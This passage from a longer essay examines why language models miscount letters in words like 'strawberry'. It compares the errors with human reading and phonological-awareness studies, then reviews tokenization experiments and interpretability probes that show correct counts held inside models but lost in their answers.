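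In 2026 Kole, Healy and Schneider tried to change comprehension by telling readers the theme of a passage either before or after they read it. This affected the comprehension ratings but not how many letters readers missed, which depended on how common the words were and whether they were spelled correctly. At least in this task, comprehension can change without affecting the number of letter errors.

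However, this can explain only a limited amount about "strawberry", because the word is neither short nor a function word, and the person asking about it has singled it out. People are good at that version of the task. In Krueger (1989), *Detection of intraword and interword letter repetition*, 20 students decided whether any letter appeared twice in single six-letter words. They took about a second when one did, and missed the repetition 7.5% of the time. They were a little slower with scrambled letters, so a familiar word on its own doesn't hide its letters. Krueger adds that the missing-letter effect disappeared when Healy and two colleagues showed readers one word at a time. Laplante and colleagues describe later experiments that did find it with single words, but at a rate of four words per second. The effect seems to need either neighbouring words or fast reading.

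A reader can also look again, though it is hard to look only at the letters. Schindler told half of his students to ignore the meaning and search each word letter by letter, and they missed just as many letters as the rest. They also recognised about as many words from the passages in a surprise memory test, so either they had disregarded the instruction or they couldn't stop themselves from reading. But the letters are still on the page, and a reader will see the f in an "of" if somebody points to it, whereas a language model that processes its input again gets the same number, 101830.

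### Speakers who cannot take a sound off a word

*Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* (Morais, Cary and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of 60 adults from a poor farming area of Portugal. Thirty had never learned to read. The other thirty had similar backgrounds but had taken reading classes at the age of 15 or later. Half of each group had to add a given sound to the beginning of whatever the experimenter said, and the other half had to remove one. For example, removing the p from "purso" leaves "urso", the Portuguese for "bear". The experimenter corrected mistakes during 15 practice trials.

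In the most important trials, people had to change made-up words, for example by turning "osa" into "posa". With real words, they could get the answer by thinking of another word that sounded similar. With made-up words, the people who had never learned to read were right 19% of the time and the late readers 72%. Half of the non-readers got every made-up word wrong. When five non-readers had to remove the m from "migó", all five failed, and three answered "amigo", which means "friend".

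Morais and colleagues considered whether the non-readers had simply misunderstood the instructions. They cited a separate experiment in which 12 other non-readers from the same background had to reverse the order of the parts of a word. This group got 48% right when the parts were syllables, as in turning "vechá" into "chave" ("key"), but 9% when the parts were single sounds. So they could follow an instruction to rearrange a word, provided the parts were large enough. Shin and Kaneko found a similar gap between words and letters in language models.

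A more serious worry is that adults who never learned to read might differ from those who did in some way that affects the test. They might even have failed to learn because they found it hard to pick out single sounds. Read, Zhang and colleagues (1986), in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing*, got around much of this by testing people who could all read. Their subjects were cooks, gardeners, tailors and other workers at a university in Beijing. All of them read Chinese characters, which stand for whole syllables. Twelve had also learned pinyin, a way of writing Chinese in Roman letters that primary schools have taught since 1958, and 18 had not, mostly because they had gone to school too early. The tasks were nearly the same as in Portugal, and so were the results:

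| Group | Made-up words | Real words |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, never learned to read | 19% | 36% |
| Portugal, learned to read late | 72% | 89% |
| Beijing, characters only | 21% | 37% |
| Beijing, characters and pinyin | 83% | 93% |

Of the two Beijing groups, the people who knew only characters were 16 years older on average and had three years less schooling. But age and education don't easily explain some of the individual cases. A cook who had learned pinyin from her children could read only five of ten simple test words, yet she removed the right sound in 14 of 20 trials. The best performer among the people who supposedly knew only characters got nine out of ten made-up words correct, and she had picked up "a little" pinyin from her son. Even a weak grasp of an alphabet seems to be enough to do the task. It may not be necessary, because one person in the characters-only group went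 from one correct answer to ten on a second attempt, although the 13 people who tried again typically didn't improve.

Nobody concludes from these scores that the Portuguese workers didn't understand Portuguese or that the Beijing gardeners didn't understand Chinese. They must have been sensitive to single sounds in some way, or they could not have told "uva" (grape) from "chuva" (rain). They mostly lacked the ability to treat a sound as a separate thing and manipulate it on request. Morais and colleagues warn that their experiment does not show whether listeners unconsciously divide speech into single sounds. Morais (1985) later also rejected the assumption that people become aware of the units of speech in the same order that they process them.

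Read and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a sound is among the harder tests, and that an easier task such as judging rhymes might show a smaller difference. This limits what we can say about how much awareness of sounds these people had. But they had been speaking their languages for decades, so their results are still evidence that this awareness doesn't come automatically with understanding.

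### The blind spot and the signals behind it

The comparison with the retina is about something people cannot report at all, which the blind spot illustrates. The nerve fibres of the retina leave the eye together at one place, which has no light-sensitive cells. You can find the resulting gap in your vision by drawing a small cross on paper and a dot about eight centimetres to its right. If you close your left eye, look at the cross with your right eye, and move the paper slowly back and forth at a distance of about 30 centimetres, the dot disappears at some point. Your visual system fills the place in with more white paper, so you don't see a hole. The French physicist Edme Mariotte described the blind spot in the 1660s, and people had presumably not suspected it before then.

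People can report what they see, such as colours, edges and faces, and can even use a trick like this one to work out where their retina has no cells, but they cannot report which cells are responding at a given moment. So a person can use a signal extremely well without being able to describe it. This part of the comparison is sound, and it shows that understanding does not require access to every detail of one's input.

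But letters are a poor counterpart to retinal signals, because models learn spellings from text, while retinal signals change every time the eye moves and nobody writes them down. The token number is a better counterpart. GPT-4o receives the number 101830 and uses it well, and nobody would think its English was worse if it couldn't report that number.

People also tend to know when they cannot tell. Someone asked which of their retinal cells are active will say they have no idea, whereas chatbots answered "two" without qualification. But people do not always notice what they miss. The blind spot went unnoticed for so long because nothing seems to be missing, and people who count three f's in the "finished files" sentence do not realize they have skipped half of them.

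### The closest human case

Of these cases, the Portuguese and Chinese speakers are the most like a language model. They used their language fluently, but in units larger than the ones the experimenters asked about. Their ability to pick out the smaller units depended much less on how well they understood speech than on whether they had learned a notation that shows each unit separately. A model likewise learns the letters of its tokens from text in which people have spelled words out. This fits Bill Benzon's suggestion that language models are illiterate "in an odd sort of way" better than the comparison with the retina.

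Language models have had a lot of spelling practice, so in that respect they resemble the cook with shaky pinyin more than the people who had never learned any. The cook could mostly do the task with only a little knowledge of an alphabet. The studies of speech sounds therefore don't explain why a model that can spell "strawberry" correctly would still miscount its r's.

These cases also don't show that language models understand anything. We know that a Portuguese textile worker understands Portuguese because she has talked with her family and neighbours all her life, so a bad score on "osa" and "posa" is very weak evidence that she doesn't. Whether a language model understands is still in dispute, so anyone who claims it does needs other evidence.

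Still, the premise that whoever understands a word can analyse its parts is false. It fails for most of the 48 adults in the two studies who had not learned an alphabet. They are ordinary speakers, and everyone was in their position before alphabets existed. A critic arguing from letter errors therefore needs the narrower premise that whoever understands a word and knows its spelling can analyse its parts.

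## Giving the model the letters one by one

If a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" only because tokenization hides the letters, it should count them correctly when a user types "s t r a w b e r r y". Researchers have run this test in several forms, with different results. In one study, separating the letters made no difference, and in another it raised accuracy from under 10% to over 80%. Most of the models tested date from 2024, but two studies from late 2026 used newer ones.

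### Ordinary words, split apart

Xu and Ma picked 500 English words at random and asked GPT-4o and eight small open models how many times a given letter occurs in each word. They then separated the letters with spaces, dashes or commas. In another version, they overrode the tokenizer to split only the word being tested into single-letter tokens. They report that no separator helped every model, and that single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lowered it. They conclude that tokenization does not cause the miscounting.

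Their choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The letter always came from the word itself and occurred 1.22 times on average, so the right answer was "one" at least 78% of the time. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten the eight open models, the best of which scored 60.8%, and come close to GPT-4o's 82.4%. Llama 3 8B scored 34.6%, so well over half of its errors must have been on letters that occur only once. For example, it answered that "confusable" has two a's. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that people who ask "how many" usually expect more than one. A model that answers this way isn't using the letters, so showing them more clearly wouldn't help.

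The same models could read text split into separate letters. Xu and Ma gave them film reviews to sort into positive and negative, and Twitter messages to sort by six emotions. On normal text, all nine scored above 90% on the reviews and above 50% on the emotions. Splitting the text lowered the scores only slightly, and they stayed far above chance. Xu and Ma take this as evidence that the models can reason about characters. But a model could also put the letters back together into words and judge the words, in which case the test is weak evidence of reasoning about characters.

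Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, got a different result for counting. They also forced single-letter tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, the successor to one of Xu and Ma's models, and its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. They asked about the most common letter in each word instead of a random one, so the answer was more often above one and the task required more actual counting. Even with every letter in its input, the model was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Single-letter tokens also lowered its score on CUTE, a benchmark made up largely of spelling and letter-editing tasks, from 68.0 to 52.7, and two other models did worse on it too.

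### Random strings and a running count

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, used strings that no model could have learned to spell. Each was a random mix of a's and b's, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, had to count the a's. When such a string is a single block, the tokenizer usually cuts it into pieces of two to four letters. With quotation marks and commas around every letter, each letter becomes a token of its own. The model either answered immediately or first wrote down a running total, letter by letter:

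| Length of string | Block, immediate answer | Block, running total | Separate letters, immediate answer | Separate letters, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For strings of 20 to 30 letters, separating the letters barely changed accuracy by itself, and writing a running total alone lowered it. Doing both raised accuracy from 15% to 82%.

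Zhang, Cao and You explain this by the way a model computes. Text passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces its next token, so if each layer can raise a count only so far, the model can't count all of a long enough string. Writing the total down gets around this, because the model can read its last number and add one. In theory a network could also count everything in parallel, but trained models don't seem to learn this reliably. Even with a running total, a model that receives "abaa" as one token still has to know that it contains three a's, and if it doesn't, the error carries through to the end. This fits the mistakes they found on the longest strings, where all of the wrong totals for blocks were too low.

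So the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Xu and Ma didn't ask for written steps in their split-letter test, and the table shows that without those steps, separating the letters helps only with short strings. When they did ask for steps, in a different experiment on intact words, GPT-4o became almost perfect. The type of string also matters. A model may already have learned to spell "confusable", so separating its letters adds little information. Separating the letters of a random string adds more, because the model can't have learned its spelling.

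Zhang, Cao and You also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having it keep a running total in every test. On the longest strings it scored 50.6% with blocks and 91.4% with commas between the letters, so the effect isn't limited to one company's model. It scored slightly lower with completely separate tokens than with commas, at 87.3%, possibly because separate tokens made the written steps so long.

One result from Zhang, Cao and You is hard to attribute to tokens hiding letters. They gave GPT-4o-mini strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, with every letter as its own token, so the z's and e's were equally visible. The model counted the z's correctly 61.6% of the time but the e's only 51.9%. The researchers suspect that the tokens for common letters carry other associations that interfere with counting ("a" is also a word, for example), but they didn't test this.

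### Which words models get wrong

Uzan and Pinter object that the separators in all such experiments add noise, lengthen the input and make it look unlike the text that models learned from. In CharBench they left the strings intact and examined which properties correlated with correct answers. The models had to reply with only a number, and they were much better at counting letters than at locating them.

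The table gives the correlation between each property and a correct answer, averaged over the seven models. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls perfectly linearly as the property increases, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relation.

| Property | Count a letter | Locate the first occurrence | Locate the last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer (count or position) | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
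| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

In counting, accuracy correlates far more strongly with the true count than with the number of tokens. In locating, accuracy falls as the token that holds the letter gets longer. Uzan and Pinter call this the strongest factor in locating. That is true of GPT-4o (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last) but not of the average model. None of these correlations is large, and even a correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between right and wrong answers.

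The number of tokens in a word is a poor measure of how much access a model has to its letters, so the −0.05 doesn't show that tokenization has nothing to do with counting. A word's letters are hidden whether it arrives as one token or three. The length of the token containing a letter is a better measure because, at its shortest, that token is the letter alone. Uzan and Pinter could calculate this length only for locating, where the question concerns a single position.

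Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, attributed the errors to counting. They gave eight models 10,000 words and asked them to list the letters in each word with their counts. GPT-4o made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the others on more than half. The models rarely listed a letter that wasn't there and usually gave the right count for letters that occur once, but errors rose sharply for letters that occur twice or more. Word frequency made practically no difference, which supports The Argument's point that "strawberry" is too familiar a word for unfamiliarity to explain the error.

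Fu and colleagues tested for an effect of tokenization by comparing words where both copies of a letter that occurs exactly twice are in one token with words where they are in two. The error rates were similar, so they concluded that tokenization isn't the main problem. This comparison has the same weakness as counting tokens, because the letters are usually inside larger chunks whether or not they share a token. Adding up across tokens doesn't seem to be especially hard, but the result doesn't show whether the model had learned how many copies each token contains.

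The pattern of errors doesn't prove that the models were counting badly, either. A model that could identify the letters in a word, but wrote "1" beside each without counting, would also get single letters right and repeated letters wrong. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) provides some evidence for it. The small Gemma and Qwen models it tested mostly gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word. The error pattern is firmer evidence that models from 2024 could generally identify which letters were in a word, so "the letters are hidden" doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

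The newer evidence gives tokenization a larger role. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. If familiarity helped, the words would be easier. But English packs about 3.2 letters into a token and random strings only 1.9, so a model sees the random strings in finer detail. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. (The other 172 showed no clear difference, so this is an effect on some tasks and models, not a general rule.)

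Larni and colleagues also report that when models had to give the length of an English word, without examples or written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because words with more tokens are mostly longer, and longer words are harder to count anyway. The comparison between words and random strings of equal length is more convincing because it holds length constant.

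The larger models in this study did well on short inputs. Given four examples, they scored at least 90% in 25 of 32 combinations of model and task. The tasks were finding the length of a word, checking for a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. The models did very badly at copying out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, where the best score was 6.75%. The English documents averaged over 2,000 characters, so most people would also need pencil and paper for this task.

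### Sight restored late

A model that has learned almost entirely from tokens of several letters has had little practice using single ones. It may not use them well straight away, just as someone born blind who gains sight through surgery as an adult doesn't see normally at first. A wrong count of "s t r a w b e r r y" may therefore be a lasting effect of tokenization rather than evidence against tokenization as the cause. This is a serious objection to Xu and Ma's conclusion. If it is right, models should handle single letters clumsily whatever the task.

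The stronger models handled single-letter tokens fairly well. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, with all the text split into single-letter tokens and no retraining. Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. But Llama often couldn't tell that a word given to it in pieces was spelled correctly, even when it could identify the word. It repeated such words with 92% accuracy. When it had to choose which of two words was misspelled, and the correct one was in pieces, its accuracy was only 55.8%, hardly better than guessing.

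Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked inside models to find out how they read this way. They fed in school science and common-sense questions one letter at a time. At each layer they compared the model's internal values with the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary, and listed the five closest matches at each letter. If "natural" appeared among the matches for the letters n-a-t-u-r-a-l, the model had apparently put the word back together. (Strictly, a match anywhere in the question counted, but a stricter check gave the same picture.) Three models rebuilt a large share of the words, and two of them lost little accuracy:

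| Model | Words rebuilt | Accuracy, normal text | Accuracy, single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

These figures are for the easier set of science questions. In the table, Qwen rebuilt fewer words than Llama but lost much less accuracy, so the amount rebuilt doesn't predict accuracy across model families. Within a family, the larger models rebuilt words earlier and lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but 2.3 points at 7 billion.

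Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use the rebuilt words. They took the internal values at the positions of each word's letters and subtracted the part that pointed towards that word. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards. Starting in the later layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Accuracy also dropped when they blocked information from passing between a word's letters in the early layers. They conclude that the models process single letters by turning them back into words, not by reasoning about letters directly.

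This changes how to interpret Xu and Ma's sentiment test. A model that turns "t e r r i b l e" back into "terrible" can judge a film review without doing anything else with the letters. The test shows that models can read letters, but not that they can count or rearrange them.

It also changes the late-sight objection. The strong models could evidently make sense of single letters, so they weren't like a patient who sees only a blur. They had a lot of practice using letters to recognise words, but little practice counting them as separate items. Schindler's students had a similar difficulty, since telling them to ignore the meaning didn't help them find letters. But Yang and colleagues tested question answering, not counting, and the letters remain in the input when the model rebuilds a word. It is a guess that rebuilding words gets in the way of counting.

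GPT-4o-mini scored 96.8% on separate letters without retraining, just by going through them and keeping a total. This limits how much the objection can explain. If lack of practice with letters were the whole problem, writing out the steps shouldn't have been enough to solve it. Lack of practice better explains why models do badly when they have to answer at once.

The obvious way to test the objection is to give a model time to get used to letters. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, did this with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 tokens to 384, which left single bytes and some special symbols, and then trained it further on several gigabytes of text. The rest of the network started out unchanged. The results without written reasoning were:

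| Test | Original model | Retrained on bytes |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, letter tasks in English | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| EXECUTE, similar tasks in Chinese | 81.6 | 93.9 |

On four general tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the two versions were too close to tell apart, and on some others the retrained one lost four to six points. Practice with letters therefore improved the letter tasks without improving general ability, as the perceptual-limit reading predicts. However, the extra training included dictionaries of characters and words, which may have helped directly with the letter tasks. The retrained model also got worse at stating how many brush strokes a Chinese character has. Neither bytes nor tokens show brush strokes, so the model has to recall the number from memory, and the retraining seems to have damaged some of that memory.

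A model that scores 84 still makes many mistakes, even though it receives every letter. CUTE combines several kinds of task, so we can't tell from the total how much of the gain, if any, came from counting.

### Where hidden letters are enough of an explanation

The perceptual-limit reading best explains errors on strings whose letters a model has no other way of knowing. For a random block of a's and b's, the model has to work out what is in each token, and separating the letters removes most of the errors as long as the model can write down its count. The reading also explains part of why models struggle to locate letters, since accuracy falls as the surrounding token gets longer. It also accounts for whatever part of the gain from retraining on bytes didn't come from the dictionaries.

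Giving the model the letters one by one helps less with the question that made these errors famous, which asks how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". Models can spell this common word, and the models of 2024 could generally identify which letters a word contains. They miscounted how often a letter occurs, and typing the letters out separately often didn't help unless the model also worked through them. Models also fail at long counts without written steps, even when every letter has its own token. Tokenization may still contribute to both failures because it gives models so little practice at treating letters as separate things, but that explanation involves what models learned to do as well as what information their input contains.

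## A correct count inside the model and a wrong count in its answer

A wrong count doesn't reveal whether the model lacked the right number or had it and answered something else. Researchers can try to find out by inspecting the internal values of open models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Ayan Datta and four colleagues did this for letter counting in models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They concluded that the models often have the correct count partway through the computation and then fail to output it.

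The researchers gave each model unfinished sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the likeliest next token as its answer, so the model could not write out any steps. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common among the 10,000 questions, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma stuck to "1", while Llama gave each number about equally often, whatever the word. The versions trained for chat mostly switched between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of these models, scored 66.5% in the test by Zheng and colleagues, so the near-chance scores depend partly on the choice of questions and wording.

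### Reading a count from a model's internal values

For each token in the prompt, a model holds a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates at every layer. Attention heads first copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the output head uses only the final token's list. In "The number of i's in distribution is", anything the model has computed about "distribution" must therefore reach the list for "is" before it can affect the answer.

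A linear probe turns one of these lists into a guess. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list, the probe calculates

$$\mathbf{z}=W\mathbf{h}$$

which gives one score for each possible count, and it picks the count with the highest score. $W$ is a table of weights that the researchers fit to examples with known answers. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for every letter, on words grouped by how often they contain it, and tested it on words it had not seen. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy depended on where the probe read:

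| Position | What the probe had to find | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Count within that token | Over 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Under 80% |

In all the models, the probes at the word's last token scored above 80% in most layers. They also gave the right count for questions that the model got wrong. The count was harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between those two positions.

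It may seem odd that a count is there at all when the letters are not in the input. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model can count without receiving single letters, because counts add up across tokens. If a word consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the number of times a letter $a$ occurs in it is

$$\#_a(\text{word})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\#_a(t_i)$$

GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain 1, 0 and 2 r's, for a total of 3. To find this total, a model only has to learn how many r's are in each token of its finite vocabulary. The probe results fit this explanation, since the counts were clearest within single tokens and the probes lost little accuracy when they had to cover a whole word.

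The probes' 80% isn't directly comparable with the models' 33%, though, because the probes had a different set of possible answers. For a rare letter like q, there are probably too few words with two of them to train on, so the only possible answers are zero and one, and guessing would score 50%. Datta and colleagues also didn't run a control task, which trains a probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise. They argue that memorising can't help on unseen words, but it might if "strawberry" is in the training set and "strawberries" is in the test set. Similar overlaps accounted for about half of the scores in Itzhak and Levy's spelling test.

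The probes also don't show whether the model did any counting in response to the question. A model might store how many r's, s's and t's a word has as part of its general description of the word, whether or not anyone asks. One could test this by probing for the counts of letters that the prompt doesn't mention. If those counts were just as easy to read, it would be more accurate to say that the model stores the word's spelling than that it counted correctly.

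### Following the answer through the layers

The logit lens shows what a model would answer if it stopped early. Researchers take the internal values at some layer and feed them straight into the output head, which normally sees only the last layer's values. Doing this at every layer produces a series of provisional answers. Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probability of the answer that the model finally gave and that of the correct one:

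$$\Delta_p=P(\text{answer given})-P(\text{correct answer})$$

They did this for about 100 wrong answers per model. The last layer raised the probability of the stock answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5 3B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B, and much of the effect came from that layer's MLP block. They call the responsible parts "negative circuits" and say these suppress the correct answer.

"Suppress" may be too strong. The gap starts near zero, because a model typically isn't predicting a number yet in its earliest layers, and it had to end up positive because all of these answers were wrong. It therefore had to grow somewhere, and the logit lens shows that it grows late. To show suppression, one would also need cases in which the correct answer was ahead and then lost its lead.

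Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the model affects the answer. The researchers run the model on one prompt, say "The number of a's in apple is", and save its internal values. Then they run it on a second prompt with a different answer, "The number of p's in apple is", and replace the values at one place with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the first prompt's answer, that place carries information that matters. They measure the movement as

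$$P_{\text{restored}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the output head's score for the first prompt's answer minus the average score of its two main rivals. A value of 1 means that the patch brings back the first prompt's result completely, and a negative value means that it pushes the other way.

Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information. Patching typically restored less than 5%, with small effects scattered over many layers, though one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5 3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%. The study used only prompt pairs in which the model leaned towards the right answer on the first prompt, so patching is less direct evidence about the errors than the logit lens is. But if many heads each carry a little of the letter information,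 it's easier to see how it could fail to reach the answer.

### Counting things that no tokenizer hides

If tokenization caused these errors, they should disappear when each item to be counted is a separate word. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, where each "apple" was exactly one token.

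| Model | Ten apples with spaces between | Ten apples with commas between |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 |

There is evidence from Llama 3.2 3B, but not from the letter study, that the correct count took the lead inside the model and then lost it. According to the logit lens, "10" was ahead of "14" in two late layers, but the MLP block in the next layer put "14" ahead again. When Venkatesh replaced that block's output with its average output on lists of different words, the model correctly counted nine apples and eleven apples but answered 11 for ten.

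This didn't work in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the block that produced "8" left the answer at 8 for nine to eleven apples and changed it to 16 for twelve or fifteen, so the removal didn't uncover a correct answer. Venkatesh's probes recovered the count almost perfectly in this model too, but they relied on just 13 lists of 3 to 15 apples, in which more apples always meant a longer prompt. A probe could therefore have recovered the count from the prompt's length.

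### A count that the output head barely reads

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, varied text length separately from the count. In the main task, models read a passage that mentioned cats several times, with other animals as distractions, and then answered how many cats there were. Garcia tested models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families, but most of the detailed results are for Qwen3 8B. With its output restricted to the digits 1 to 9, that model got 13.7% right, while a probe reading its internal values got 98.7%.

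Garcia's explanation is geometric. The output head has a row of weights for every token, and it scores a token by multiplying that row with the internal values and adding up the results. A probe also has a row of weights, which defines a direction: as the count rises, the internal values move along it. The cosine measures how closely the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$ matches the output head's row $\mathbf{e}_k$ for the number $k$:

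$$\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{e}_k)=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_k\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same. If the cosine is 0, they are at right angles, and moving the internal values along $\mathbf{w}$ leaves the score for $k$ unchanged. Garcia found an average absolute cosine of 0.016, and at most 0.032 in any layer. Two random directions in Qwen3 8B's 4,096-dimensional space average about $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)}\approx 0.012$, so the output head's digit rows matched the count direction hardly better than chance. A probe for the token the model was about to output reached 0.115, so the large number of dimensions doesn't force every cosine to be that small.

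As a test, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 and left the rest of the model alone. With answers restricted to those digits, this helped on every task:

| Task | Unmodified | Probe, rounded | Nine rows retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cats | 13.7% | 98.7% | 60.7% |
| Count a letter | 49.3% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Give the length of a list | 57.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Add two numbers | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

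When the repaired model's output was unrestricted, it got 0% of the cat questions right. It usually began with words such as "Let's see", and changing the digit rows doesn't prevent that. To improve unrestricted answers, Garcia had to retrain parts of the attention heads throughout the model, which raised accuracy to 83.1% on a mixture of tasks.

The repair is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nine retrained rows that choose a digit are effectively another linear probe in the output head's place. Their success confirms that the correct count is in the model's final values, but an earlier probe had already shown that.

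A low cosine also can't be enough to cause the errors. On more natural counting questions, about flowers in a park or items in a recipe, the unmodified model got 88.7% right even though the cosine was just as low, at 0.015. Garcia takes the low cosine here as a sign that the bottleneck is general, but later layers can probably convert a count from the direction where a probe finds it into one that the output head reads. If so, they do this well for the natural questions and badly for the artificial ones.

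### Seven models with different mistakes

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave the same 1,300 lists to seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each list had 3 to 15 items in brackets, and the model had to give the number of items. Some lists contained common English words and others random strings of letters and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item. If cutting items into pieces makes them hard to count, the random strings should have been harder. They were easier for every model:

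| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Slightly worse on odd lengths |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | The same |
| R1-Distill 32B | 45% | 70% | The same |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few middling numbers |

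Ait Hou and colleagues point out that random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, which could help a model keep track of them. The result rules out the idea that more tokens per item means more errors, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input. It also doesn't apply directly to counting letters, because a model can count whole items without knowing which letters are in each token.

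The differences between the models are harder to explain by the input. With common words, Qwen2.5 32B counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists, where it tended to answer 12. Given the same lists, Llama 3.1 70B nearly always erred on the low side. If both models had the same difficulty reading the items, their mistakes should be more similar.

Probes found the right count in 85% to 96% of the cases where a model had answered wrongly. When Ait Hou and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, the probes scored about 7%, so memorising doesn't explain their accuracy. But a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. It had picked up a signal that distinguishes the lengths it was trained on but isn't a general counter.

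The same mistake also had different causes in different models. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP block fixed 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in the two Qwen models where it was tried, but under 6% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

### The pull of probable answers

Many of these wrong answers are common numbers, like 1, 8 or 12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer a reason to expect this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Next-token prediction rewards a model for favouring common continuations, so they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely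 sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. In one counting example, GPT-4 answered 30 for both a string of 30 letters and a string of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

This can be put as a rule for combining evidence:

$$P(\text{count}\mid\text{evidence})\propto P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{count})\times P(\text{count})$$

Suppose the model's internal evidence about a word favours the correct count, "three", over "two" by two to one, but "two" is four times as common an answer to letter-counting questions. Then "two" comes out ahead by two to one. The model would have information about the letters and still give the wrong number.

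It would also help explain why probes do so much better than models. In the studies of letters, cats and lists, the probes were trained on examples in which each count was about equally common, so their training didn't favor common numbers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if a probe can find the right count 95% of the time, the evidence for that count is strong, and weighing it sensibly against how common the number is would seldom change the answer.

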